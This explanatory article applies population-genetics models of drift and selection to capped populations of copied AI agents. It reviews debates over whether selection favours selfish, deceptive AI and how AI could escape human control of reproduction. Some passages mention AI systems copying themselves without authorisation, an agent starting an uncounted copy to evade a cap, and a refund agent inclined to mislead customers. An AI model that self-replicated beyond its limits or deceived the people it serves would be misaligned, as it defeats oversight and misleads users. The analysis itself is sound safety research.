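# Genetic drift in small capped AI populations

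## Copy caps and the two ways a population's values can change

Genetic drift is change in a population's make-up caused by chance differences in which members leave copies of themselves. Natural selection is change caused by traits that help their bearers survive or multiply. Both occur in every real population, and biologists have known for about a century that chance matters more when the population is small. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps) form populations too, since companies start, copy, modify and shut them down. A copy cap limits how many copies of an agent, or of a family of agents, may exist at once. If a cap kept the population small enough, chance might affect which values the agents end up with more than selection does. Few people have written about this exact possibility, so any answer has to draw on population genetics and on a separate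 debate about whether AI systems evolve at all.

Suppose a company runs ten copies of one agent to handle customer refunds. Nine have their *intended values*, the values their developers meant them to have. A memory update has left the tenth slightly more willing to shade the truth to close a case, and any copy the company makes of it will share that tendency. Under a rule, the company may start a new copy only when an old one stops. For each replacement, it picks one agent to copy and one to shut down, so the total stays at ten.

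The odd agent is a *variant*, meaning that its values differ from the others' in a way that its copies inherit. The change that produced it is a *mutation*. In biology the word suggests a random copying error, but for AI agents it covers any heritable change in values, whether from training, memory, a rewritten prompt or a deliberate redesign. An agent that turns curt for one conversation because a user was rude is not a variant if its copies stay as polite as before.

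Suppose the variant's leaning has no effect on which agents the company copies or shuts down. In the Moran process, a standard model of a population of fixed size, the first replacement then has a 9% chance of producing a second variant, a 9% chance of removing the only one, and an 82% chance of leaving the count at one. Over many replacements the number of variants moves up and down with no preferred direction, which is called *drift*. This continues until the count reaches either zero, after which only a new mutation can bring the variant back, or ten, when no agent with the old values is left to copy. Biologists call the second outcome *fixation*, meaning that every member of the population descends from one variant and carries it. Since no trait affects which agents are copied or shut down, each of the original ten is equally likely to become the ancestor of all the later ones, so the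 variant has a one in ten chance of fixation.

Now suppose the variant closes cases faster, and the company copies fast closers slightly more often. The variant's *fitness*, its rate of being copied relative to the rest, might be 1.05, which gives it a *selective advantage* of 0.05, or 5%. *Selection* is the change that results when operators copy or keep some variants more often because of their traits. Here it changes the odds for the first replacement from 9% each way to 9.4% for a gain and 9.0% for a loss. This effect is small compared with chance, so the variant will most likely still disappear. Whether selection outweighs chance in the long run depends on the population size multiplied by the selective advantage.

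### Whether selection acts on AI systems

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, restates the three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), some must survive and reproduce better than others (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect (heredity). These conditions don't require genes or living things. The ten refund agents meet all three once the company copies fast closers more often. Before that, they lack differential fitness, so only drift can change the mix.

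In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI development as a whole meets the conditions for natural selection. Variation will exist because businesses, armies and private users want different things and adapt general models to suit themselves. Heredity is easier to establish because it requires only some resemblance between generations. Developers copy models outright or build new ones by modifying old ones, and even when they train from scratch they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. Systems also reproduce at different rates because people keep and copy the ones that serve them well, but Hendrycks argues that a system would also spread by merely seeming useful, being awkward to switch off, or gaining influence over decision-makers.

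Hendrycks uses "selfishness" roughly as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. In one example, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous companies tell theirs not to get caught. An agent under the looser constraint can do everything the other can and a few things more, so it will tend to do better over many tasks, and companies whose agents do worse will copy the more successful designs. This can happen even if nobody wants an agent that breaks the law. Hendrycks concludes that careful work by some developers is not enough, because less altruistic agents built by others would outcompete theirs.

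Hendrycks also writes that the least constrained systems will "drift the furthest" from their intended nature. He uses "drift" in the everyday sense common in writing on AI safety, where "value drift" can mean any gradual departure from what developers wanted. A population geneticist would call the process he describes selection, since competition drives it.

The argument makes a good case that selection can act on AI systems, but it doesn't establish how strongly, and Hendrycks claims only that selection may be a dominant force. Lewontin's conditions don't settle this because they don't include population size. Ten agents can meet them as fully as ten million, yet chance may still determine most of what happens in the group of ten. If a copy cap worked, it would do so by keeping the population small enough for chance to outweigh selection.

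Boudry and Friederich point to a different gap. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. One should expect selfishness from blind selection, where nobody is choosing. When humans control reproduction, which is the usual test of whether an animal is domesticated, the outcome depends on what the humans want. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality, much as some owners have bred dogs for viciousness.

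Boudry and Friederich also borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending partly on how much an individual's success is due to its own features rather than to accident. This comes close to the idea of drift, though they are mainly interested in who does the selecting.

### The 2026 exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a "breeder" setting, where humans decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, from an "ecosystem" setting, where selection arises from an open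 environment and humans gradually lose control. The researchers expect selfish replication in an ecosystem to lead to cheating, parasitism and deception. They draw on biology and on decades of experiments with evolving computer programs, in which such behaviour appeared even in very simple systems.

They don't think breeding is safe either. Farmers have mostly bred animals and plants for traits that leave them as easy to manage as before. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of it. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's main recommendation is that humans keep complete central control over AI reproduction. Partial control would select for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant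 bacteria. A copy cap would have the same problem. If one of the ten refund agents could start an eleventh copy on a server that nobody counts, only its descendants would be free to multiply.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that AI is domesticated and has not gone feral, meaning that it does not reproduce outside human control. Quillette published a magazine version, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in May 2026, and PNAS later published a condensed version as a commentary. Much of the disagreement is over borderline cases. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards open-ended evolution. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests the result. Boudry considers this breeding, because humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring.

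They disagree in a similar way about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three wrote that with so many people copying and modifying these models for their own ends, the situation looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that these people are still breeders, even if there are thousands of them. Nobody ran a central programme for medieval crops or dogs, and breeders with different tastes bred their lineages in different directions.

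Boudry also argues that greater ability doesn't have to bring a wish to escape, since decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human without making them harder to control. Chess programs seem a poor guide, though, because they can only choose moves, whereas an agent that handles refunds can at least mislead a customer or a manager.

In their July 2026 *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against grave harm. They added that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge the systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses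 in their host machines.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the appeal to precaution ignores what is lost by doing without a technology, with nuclear power as one example. Dog breeders also judged their animals from the outside for thousands of years. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two camps are closer on policy than the tone suggests.

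The self-copying experiments seem the most important of these findings, because both camps' hopes depend on human control of reproduction. Müller and colleagues grant that evolution did not produce the ability to self-copy. Still, as long as no AI system could copy itself, humans controlled copying without having to enforce it, and now somebody has to.

Boudry's two essays and the July reply don't discuss population size, which matters even to a committed breeder. In a herd of ten, a trait the breeder mildly dislikes can spread to every animal by chance, while in a herd of ten thousand even mild culling will usually keep it rare. So even if we call a population "domesticated" and know who is choosing, we still need to know its size to judge how much the choosing achieves.

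### Limits on replication, proposed and hypothetical

A copy cap limits how many copies exist at one time. It doesn't determine which agents the operator copies, how the agents change between copyings, or how fast the operator replaces them. The speed of replacement could matter a good deal. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that an operator can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a copy of the newest edition, and they expect economic pressure to favor frequent erasure and replacement. Ten agents that each last an hour go through 720 generations in thirty days, which would take humans 18,000 years at 25 years per generation.

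Selection also does not strictly need copying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations as a proof of concept that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce, provided that their interactions with the environment change the mix of variants over time. Something similar might happen under any cap if an operator never copied agents, but retired the least useful ones and let the rest keep rewriting their own memories.

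Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to "gate replication" and treat model variants as genetic material. In a July 2026 PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh found Müller and colleagues' distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but hard to govern without measurable thresholds. They would have regulators check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach in the outside world. Their suggested thresholds include no autonomous acquisition of cloud computing, no unsupervised self-deployment, and signed, revocable agent variants. These thresholds govern how copying happens but don't cap the number of copies.

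Shulman and Bostrom come closest to proposing a cap. They imagine people who could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They argue that societies would surely restrict reproduction in that case, perhaps through a quota of permits, and that similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can multiply as fast. Their concern is that unrestricted reproduction could bankrupt welfare systems and let whoever can afford the most copies win elections.

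In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a tentative list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of governments and electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. They also return to the worries about welfare systems and elections, and add a further reason to regulate AI reproduction, which is to prevent the creation of minds that would not have adequately good lives.

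None of these proposals specifies a number of copies. Rana and Singh add that many current governance frameworks focus on matters such as intended use, capability and human oversight, which would not by themselves reveal that a system had become a population of persisting, changing agents open to selection. As of late 2026, a numerical cap is best treated as a hypothetical policy. Small populations could easily arise without one, for example if a company's budget covers only ten running agents.

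A tight cap on copies would not necessarily leave value change to chance. Hendrycks's argument requires selection to be strong enough to favour selfish traits, and among ten agents, selection has little effect on a trait that gives only a slight advantage. But the advantage could be large, ten copies of one model may not behave like ten independent animals, and engineers redesign agents deliberately.

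If chance did take over, it would give neither the untruthful refund agent nor the nine honest ones an advantage, so the population might be no safer. A cap small enough to weaken the selection that spreads bad variants would also weaken *purifying selection*, which removes variants that depart from a favoured state. If training or memory updates then produced dishonest variants more often than honest ones (a *mutation bias*), little would stop dishonesty from becoming common.

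## How population size decides between selection and chance

The odds for the ten refund agents came from the Moran process, which the statistician Moran introduced in 1958. He modified an older model by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which each new generation replaces the previous one all at once. In Moran's version, births and deaths happen one at a time, which suits a company that starts a new agent whenever an old one stops.

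The company picks an agent to copy with probability proportional to the agent's fitness, and picks one to shut down without regard to fitness. It may pick the same agent for both, which leaves the mix unchanged. In a population of N agents, N replacements count as one generation.

To raise the number of variants, the company has to copy a variant and shut down an ordinary agent. With i variants among N agents, the probability of this is

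ri/(ri + N − i) × (N − i)/N

To lower it, the company has to copy an ordinary agent and shut down a variant, which has probability

(N − i)/(ri + N − i) × i/N

Dividing the second expression by the first gives 1/r, the ratio of losses to gains. Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, derive the same ratio for a version of the model in which a new copy never replaces its own parent. The ratio doesn't depend on the current mix, so with a fitness of 1.05, gains outnumber losses by 21 to 20 whether the population contains one copy of the variant or nine.

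Nobody would notice such a slight bias over a handful of replacements. How much it matters depends on how long the count can fluctuate before it reaches zero or N.

### Why chance fades as the population grows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* illustrates drift with an urn of coloured balls. A blindfolded person who draws many balls will come close to the urn's mix of colours, while one who draws only a few may get a very different mix. Abrams (2024) points out in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift* that drift is stronger in small populations for essentially this reason, because small samples vary more than large ones.

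Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, gave a formula for the size of the effect in a population of N individuals. If a fraction q of the genes are of one type, the fraction in the next generation has mean q and variance q(1 − q)/2N. The formula has a 2 because each plant or animal in the model carries two copies of every gene. Agents carry only one set of values each, and in the Moran process the variance over a generation is about 2q(1 − q)/N.

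If half the agents are variants, chance alone typically changes that share by about 21 percentage points in one generation in a population of ten, and by about 2.2 points in a population of 1000. These random changes shrink with the square root of the population size, so they are about a tenth as large in a population a hundred times bigger.

A 5% advantage raises the share by about 1.2 points per generation in both populations. Even among 1000 agents, chance moves the share more than selection does in any single generation. Selection prevails there because it keeps moving the share in the same direction, while the random moves partly cancel. Over a hundred generations, the random moves add up to only about ten times one generation's noise. In a population of ten, selection has much less time to build up, because a neutral variant that starts with half the population disappears or takes over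 after six or seven generations on average.

### The chance that one variant takes over

The fixation chance is easy to derive because the ratio of losses to gains is constant. If f(i) is the chance that a variant with i copies reaches fixation, then f(0) = 0 and f(N) = 1. The next change in the count is either a gain, which raises the chance to f(i + 1), or a loss, which lowers it to f(i − 1). f(i) is the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each change is. Since a loss is 1/r times as likely as a gain, the rise from f(i) to f(i + 1) must be 1/r times the size of the fall from f(i) to f(i − 1).

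The first copy therefore adds f(1) to the chance, the second adds f(1)/r, the third f(1)/r², and so on. All N steps together must come to 1, which gives

f(1) = 1/(1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

For a neutral variant r is 1, every term in the sum is 1, and the chance is 1/N.

Biologists knew most of this well before Moran. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) traces the first formulas to Haldane, Fisher and Wright. Wright's contribution appeared in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931). *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (Kimura, 1962) then gave a general formula that includes the earlier results as special cases. Kimura noted that it also holds for organisms with a single set of genes and for plants that reproduce asexually, which are the closest living counterparts to copied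 software. But Kimura's derivation assumes a fairly large population, while the formula for the Moran process is exact even for ten agents.

The variant with a 5% advantage has a 0.048 chance of fixation in a population of 1000, about 48 times the neutral chance of 0.001. In a population of ten, its chance is 0.123, only 1.2 times the neutral chance of 0.1. The variant is more likely to take over the smaller population, but its advantage adds very little there, and the chance is higher mostly because a single agent starts as a tenth of the population.

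A variant with a fitness of 1/1.05 has about a 3 in 10^23 chance of fixation among 1000 agents, which is effectively zero, but a 0.080 chance among ten. If dishonesty made a refund agent slightly less likely to leave copies, the company could rely on selection to keep dishonest agents from taking over a population of 1000. In a population of ten, selection would prevent only about a fifth of the takeovers that would happen if dishonesty had no effect on copying.

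### Where the balance tips

Even in the population of 1000, about 95% of variants with the 5% advantage die out, because a single copy can be lost in one unlucky replacement, however useful it is. The chance of fixation rises to 62% once the variant has 20 copies and to 95% once it has 60. A favoured variant becomes more or less safe at around 1/s copies, here 20. A population of ten cannot hold 20 copies, so chance can eliminate the variant at any point before it takes over. Selection starts to matter when the population is large enough to hold about 1/s copies, that is, when Ns is about 1.

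When a variant's advantage s is small, its chance of fixation relative to a neutral variant's depends almost entirely on Ns, the population size times the advantage. The ratio is about Ns/(1 − e^(−Ns)), where s is negative for a disadvantage.

| Ns | Variant with an advantage | Variant with an equal disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times neutral | 0.95 times neutral |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
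| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.0005 |

The change is gradual, and Ns = 1 is in the middle of it. Wright gave matching figures in 1942. Advantages of 1/(2N), 4/(2N) and 16/(2N) made a mutation 1.6, 4.1 and 16 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, while disadvantages of 1/(2N) and 4/(2N) reduced its chance to 0.58 and 0.075 of the neutral value. These advantages and disadvantages are for individuals with two copies of the mutation, and a single copy has half the effect.

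Other models put the transition at a slightly different population size. Kimura's formula for a single mutation has 4Ns where the Moran formula has approximately Ns. One factor of two arises because each individual has two gene copies, and the other because drift makes populations uniform twice as fast in Moran's model as in Wright's. This difference in drift also means that a variant with a 5% advantage in a large population survives almost 10% of the time if whole generations are replaced together, but 4.8% of the time if agents are replaced one by one. A company that restarted all its agents on the same night would be closer to Wright's model, so selection would still outweigh chance in a population about half as large. Real populations also differ from both models in other ways, which biologists account for with the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population with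 as much drift as the real one.

The strength of selection relative to chance depends on population size multiplied by selective advantage, so a small population weakens selection only on small differences. Among ten agents, selection starts to outweigh chance at an advantage of around 10%. A variant that the company copies twice as readily as the rest has a 50% chance of taking over, compared with 10% for a neutral variant, and one that it copies half as readily has a chance of about one in a thousand. A cap of ten would therefore do little to stop the spread of a trait that made an agent much more attractive to its operator. The operator could also still weed out an agent with obvious faults.

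No cap is high enough to eliminate drift. Biologists often say that a model without drift has an "infinite population", but Abrams argues that the phrase is figurative. Taken literally, it makes no sense, because evolution is change in the shares of different types, and half of a countably infinite population is as large as the whole. Whether one can ignore drift depends on the question. Ignoring it is harmless when predicting the fate of a variant that already has 300 copies out of 1000 and a 5% advantage, but gives the wrong answer 95% of the time for a single new copy with the same advantage.

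Chance also matters in large populations when selection itself is erratic. Kimura considered an advantage that varies at random from one generation to the next. If its average is a tenth of its variance, a variant that starts with 1% of a very large population has only about a 3% chance of taking over. A steady advantage of the same average size would make success almost certain. A company that rewarded speed one week and thoroughness the next might have a similar effect on any number of agents. So population size alone does not seem to determine whether change is adaptive or random.

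### From one variant's chances to a rate of change

The fixation chance is the probability that a single existing variant takes over the population. How often a population's values change also depends on how often new variants appear. If each new copy has a chance u of carrying a heritable change of a given kind, N copies per generation produce Nu new variants on average. Multiplying Nu by the fixation chance gives the average number of takeovers per generation.

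| Kind of change | Takeovers per generation, N = 1000 | Takeovers per generation, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% advantage (r = 1.05) | about 48u | about 1.2u |
| Neutral (r = 1) | u | u |
| Mirror-image disadvantage (r = 1/1.05) | almost none | about 0.8u |

Cutting the population from 1000 to 10 nearly removes the difference between favoured, neutral and opposed variants. Variants that selection favours take over much less often, and those it opposes go from almost never taking over to doing so nearly as often as neutral ones.

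The rate at which neutral changes become fixed doesn't depend on population size. A population of ten produces a hundredth as many neutral variants as a population of 1000, but each has a hundred times the chance of fixation, so the two effects cancel exactly. *Evolutionary models for simple biosystems* (2008) gives this derivation for the Moran process. The same result follows from tracing ancestry backwards. All living agents eventually trace back to one common ancestor, so the changes that the whole population shares built up along a single line of descent. That line collects neutral changes at a rate of u per generation, regardless of population size.

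A copy cap, whether set at ten or ten thousand, therefore does not slow the long-run loss of agents' intended values through neutral changes, which make no difference to copying. This follows directly from the population geneticists' model, though none of them was writing about AI. Suppose that each refund agent lasts about an hour and that one new copy in a thousand carries a neutral change in values. The whole group will then adopt a new neutral change about once every 42 days. At the same mutation rate, changes with the 5% advantage would take over about every 34 days, and changes with the mirror-image disadvantage about every 52.

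The neutral rate became well known through a dispute about molecular evolution. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura used differences between the proteins of living mammals to estimate that about one nucleotide pair (one "letter" of DNA) had been replaced every two years across the genome. Haldane had earlier estimated that selection could replace a gene variant only about once in 300 generations, because every replacement requires the deaths or failed reproduction of those without the new variant. Kimura calculated that no mammal could sustain such losses if selection drove replacements at the observed rate, and concluded that most of the changes must have been neutral or nearly so. This became known as the neutral theory of molecular evolution. It concerns changes in DNA and is compatible with extensive selection on visible traits.

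In the 1970s, Kimura's colleague Tomoko Ohta developed the nearly neutral theory, which holds that many mutations are slightly harmful, and that selection removes them from large populations while some spread through small ones by chance. The third row of the table shows this case. On this view, whether a mutation is effectively neutral depends on the size of the population as well as the size of the disadvantage. The same would apply to a value change that makes an operator 1% less likely to choose an agent for copying. In a population of 1000, where Ns is 10, the change would practically never take over, but in a population of ten its chance of taking over would be within about 5% of a neutral change's.

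Wright recognised the danger for small populations in 1942. Selection weakens as a population shrinks, but mutation continues at the same rate, and random mutations are more likely to harm an organism than to improve it. He concluded that a population that stays small for a long time will probably go extinct. He was more favourable about moderately small populations, where chance keeps changing the mix of genes and can produce useful combinations that direct selection would never have reached. Both conclusions assume something about the direction of mutations, and the long-run balance between two sets of values depends on that direction as well as on the fixation chances.

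McCandlish and Stoltzfus explain that multiplying the two numbers works only if mutations are so rare that each new variant dies out or takes over before the next one appears. Their rule of thumb for organisms with paired genes is that 8N²u should be far below 1, and the counterpart for the Moran process is N²u. Ten agents meet the condition if heritable changes occur in one new copy per thousand, since N²u is then 0.1. For 1000 agents, the mutation rate would have to be well below one in a million. Agents that rewrite their own memories may change far more often than that. Several favoured variants will then compete at once, so 48u is best read as an upper limit. The neutral rate still holds, since the argument from a single line of descent doesn't require mutations to be rare.

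McCandlish and Stoltzfus complain that biologists often treat such models as a general description of evolution, when they describe only one regime that may or may not be common in nature. The same caution applies to AI agents. But McCandlish and Stoltzfus also suggest that the method might work wherever separate events introduce new heritable types into a population, such as infection or the transfer of genes between species. An edit to one agent's stored instructions seems to be such an event.

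### How long a takeover lasts

The rates measure how often takeovers happen in the long run, but a cap also affects how long each one takes. Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, calculated the average time to fixation, excluding variants that die out. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation*, restated the neutral result as about 4Ne generations, where Ne is the effective population size, and added the full distribution of times, which has a standard deviation a little over half the average and a long tail of slow cases.

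In the Moran process, a neutral variant that takes over the population needs (N − 1)² replacements on average, according to Hindersin and Traulsen's formula, or nine in a population of four. If the company may pick the same agent for copying and removal, some replacements change nothing and the average rises to N(N − 1). With N replacements to a generation, that is N − 1 generations, or nine in a population of ten and 999 in a population of 1000.

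If each refund agent lasts an hour, a successful neutral variant takes about nine hours to spread to all ten agents, but would take nearly six weeks to spread through a population of 1000. In the group of ten, nine in ten neutral variants fail, and these disappear in about two hours on average. An overseer who sampled the ten agents once a day might find them all with their intended values on Monday and all with the same changed values on Tuesday, and never see a mixed group. With 1000 agents, the overseer would have weeks to compare the agents that had changed with those that had not.

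The cap also affects how value changes are spread across agents, but not the average amount of neutral change. At one change per thousand copies, each agent has about a 50% chance of carrying at least one new neutral change after a month of hourly replacement, whether the population is 10 or 1000. Ten agents will nearly always share the same changes, because their most recent common ancestor lived only about nine hours earlier, while different groups among 1000 agents will carry different changes. A tight cap therefore replaces a gradual spread of differences with occasional shifts across the whole population. Whether that is worse depends on whether an operator would rather have a few odd agents all the time or a uniform group that occasionally becomes odd all at once.

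The length of a takeover is weak evidence of its cause. In the Moran process, a disfavoured variant that succeeds takes exactly as long, on average, as a favoured variant whose advantage mirrors the other's disadvantage. The disfavoured variant succeeds less often because it needs a run of luck.

All these figures are for populations in which a new copy can replace any other agent. Hindersin and Traulsen examined populations of four in which copies can replace only their neighbours. On a ring, where each member has two neighbours, the fixation chance is unchanged and a successful neutral variant takes ten replacements instead of nine. On a star, where three outer members connect only to a central one, it takes about 23. The star also makes favoured variants more likely to succeed and disfavoured ones less likely. An operator can therefore strengthen or weaken selection by changing which agents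 can replace each other, even if the number of copies stays fixed.

### Disputes over the meaning of drift

Biologists and philosophers agree that drift involves chance but disagree about what the word covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem that the philosopher John Beatty raised in 1984. Selection makes fitter organisms likely, but not certain, to leave more offspring. When less fit organisms happen to leave more, Beatty thought it hard to say whether this is an improbable outcome of selection or a case of drift. Roberta Millstein answered in 2002 that "drift" and "selection" should refer to processes, not outcomes. She defined drift as a process in which heritable differences don't causally affect reproductive success, and selection as one in which they do. Under her definitions, a process of selection is still selection when less fit organisms happen to leave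 more offspring.

The formulas are the same whether one attributes a disadvantaged agent's success to drift or to an unlikely result of selection. Either way, a refund agent with the mirror-image disadvantage has an 8% chance of taking over a group of ten. On Millstein's usage, it would be misleading to say that a small cap replaces selection with drift, because the company still prefers some agents to others. The preference just has little effect on the outcome. Population geneticists who call the chance element drift, even while selection is acting, mean much the same thing.

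The distinction between process and outcome matters when someone tries to infer the cause of a result. Suppose an auditor finds that all ten refund agents have the same new trait, and wants to know whether the company's way of choosing agents to copy has been rewarding it. The fixation chance of a favoured variant with relative fitness r, divided by that of a variant with fitness 1/r, is r^(N−1). For a 5% advantage and ten agents, this is about 1.55. If the two kinds of change arise equally often, a trait that has taken over is only about one and a half times as likely to be one the company rewards as one it penalises. With 1000 agents, the ratio is more than 10^21, so the auditor could be sure that the company rewards the trait rather than penalises it.

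## What counts as the population when AI systems are copied

The ten refund agents were easy to count because each could change on its own and pass the change on to its copies. Many deployments don't work like this. A company might run a million instances of one model, start each from the same weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training) and the same instructions, and delete whatever each instance has written when its conversation ends. The instances will behave differently because they meet different customers, but later copies won't inherit the differences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, drift, like selection, requires heritable variation, so neither can operate among the million instances. Cutting them to ten would not change their values. Ten agents with separate memories, however, may hold ten heritable variants if the company copies the memories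 too.

The number set by a copy cap is rarely the N in the fixation formula. N depends on what a copy inherits, and drift also depends on how much agents differ in the number of copies they leave and on which agents can replace which others.

### What a copy inherits

Copying an agent can mean copying the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), or the agent's entire conversation so far, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart. A bad habit that an agent picked up from its own notes is heritable if the copy includes the conversation, but disappears with that agent if the copy includes only the weights.

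Models pass on similarities through their weights. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, and others then fine-tune the result. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces these lineages on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Related models were more alike than random pairs, but the similarity fell as more generations separated them. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that in two families of image-recognition networks, measured similarity to the original also fell with each round of fine-tuning.

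Memories can make agents differ even when they share all their weights. In the simulation in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), every agent ran on the same Llama 2 model and began with no personality or memories. They moved around a shared space and exchanged messages with nearby agents. Because they received different messages, they built up different memories and acted differently. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) cites several later studies with similar results, including one in which agents formed stances that could override their initial identities. These experiments are good evidence of variation, but whether the differences are heritable depends on what an operator copies.

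One fleet can contain several populations of different sizes. For example, a company might run 1000 refund agents on four fine-tuned versions of one model, with 20 prompts for different kinds of customer and a separate memory for each agent.

| Where a value change is stored | Number of units that can change separately |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 4 |
| Prompts | 20 |
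| Memories | 1000 (heritable only if the company copies memories) |

A change with a 5% advantage is about 48 times as likely as a neutral one to take over if it is in a memory. If it is in a prompt, and the company occasionally replaces one prompt with a copy of another, it is only about 1.5 times as likely as a neutral one to take over, because N is 20. A change to the original weights has no competing variants and reaches every agent once the company rebuilds its four versions.

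It is not obvious which of these units is "the agent". In the 2025 essay *The Pando Problem*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree is an individual in that felling it leaves the others standing, but the grove is arguably one organism. An individual AI could likewise be one conversation, all the instances of one set of weights, or a family of models that keeps its name and character through many updates. Kulveit also thinks developers could probably recreate an AI character fairly faithfully by fine-tuning a different model. A cap on copies of the original weights would not apply to the recreated character, even though it would have inherited the original character's values.

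Philosophers haven't settled whether separate memories and plans make simultaneous runs of a model different agents, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists this among the open questions. Population geneticists can leave it open, because they only need to know whether a difference in one run will reappear in the runs copied from it.

Some copies count towards a cap without adding to the population size, N. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. If the copies all stop when the job is done, and nobody copies them or saves what they learned, they are more like a plant's leaves than its offspring. Counting variants is also hard, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

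### Effective population size

Biologists have long known that a head count is a poor guide to drift, so they use the effective population size instead. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply this idea to habits and skills that people learn from each other. They measure drift in real populations against drift in Wright's model of an idealised one, and stress that each trait has its own effective size, which depends on how people pass it on.

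If each member has one parent and the population stays at N, the effective size is

(N − 1)/V

where V is the variance in the number of offspring per member. In Wright's model V is about 1, so the effective size is about N. In the Moran process V is about 2, because agents that happen to survive longer leave more copies, which explains why drift is twice as fast there.

Real operators may copy their agents much less evenly than either model assumes. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives the example of ten animals that have 75 offspring between them. The effective size is about 10 if all ten contribute roughly equally, 5.3 if five of them have 15 offspring each and the others have none, and 1.8 if one has 50 and another has 25. The figures would differ slightly for agents, which have one parent instead of two, but the pattern would be the same. In one of Deffner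 and colleagues' models, everybody learns from a few role models, chosen at random in each generation, and the effective size is the number of role models. If a company regularly refilled 1000 places with copies of three randomly chosen agents, its agent population would have an effective size of three.

Chance events that kill relatives together also lower the effective size. Waples mentions predators that raid a nest and kill siblings. A server failure that wiped out all the agents descended from one parent would have the same effect. Selection also lowers the effective size because it makes some members leave many more offspring than others, as *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* explains.

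Fluctuating numbers matter too. The diversity that a population loses to drift in one generation is proportional to 1/N, so, as *What does effective population size tell us about loss of allelic variation?* explains, the smallest generations dominate the total. The right average is the harmonic mean, which one finds by averaging the reciprocals of the sizes and then taking the reciprocal of the result. For nine generations at 1000 and one at 10, this gives

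10/(9/1000 + 1/10) ≈ 92

although the ordinary average is 901. Biologists call such a temporary collapse a bottleneck. Deffner and colleagues calculate that a population with this history would hold about 41 variants of a cultural trait if one learner in ten invented a new one. A steady population of 500 would hold about 223.

Even rapid growth does little to offset the genetic drift caused by a small starting population. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* describes simulations in which a virus population repeatedly grew from 23 to a million over 13 generations. The harmonic mean of the population size was 176, and a model with a constant population size still estimated the strength of selection accurately.

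Drift depends mostly on the lowest number of agents in the population over time, which a cap does not limit. An operator could cause a bottleneck without meaning to, for example by moving to a new data centre with ten saved agents and then building the fleet back up to 1000. If 5% of the old agents carried a variant, there is a 60% chance that none of ten agents saved at random would have it. Otherwise, the variant's share among the saved agents would be at least double its old share.

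### Limits on existing copies and on new ones

If a company is limited to ten agents, has all ten running, and never shuts one down, it makes no further copies, so copying causes neither drift nor selection. The mix of values can then change only if the agents themselves change.

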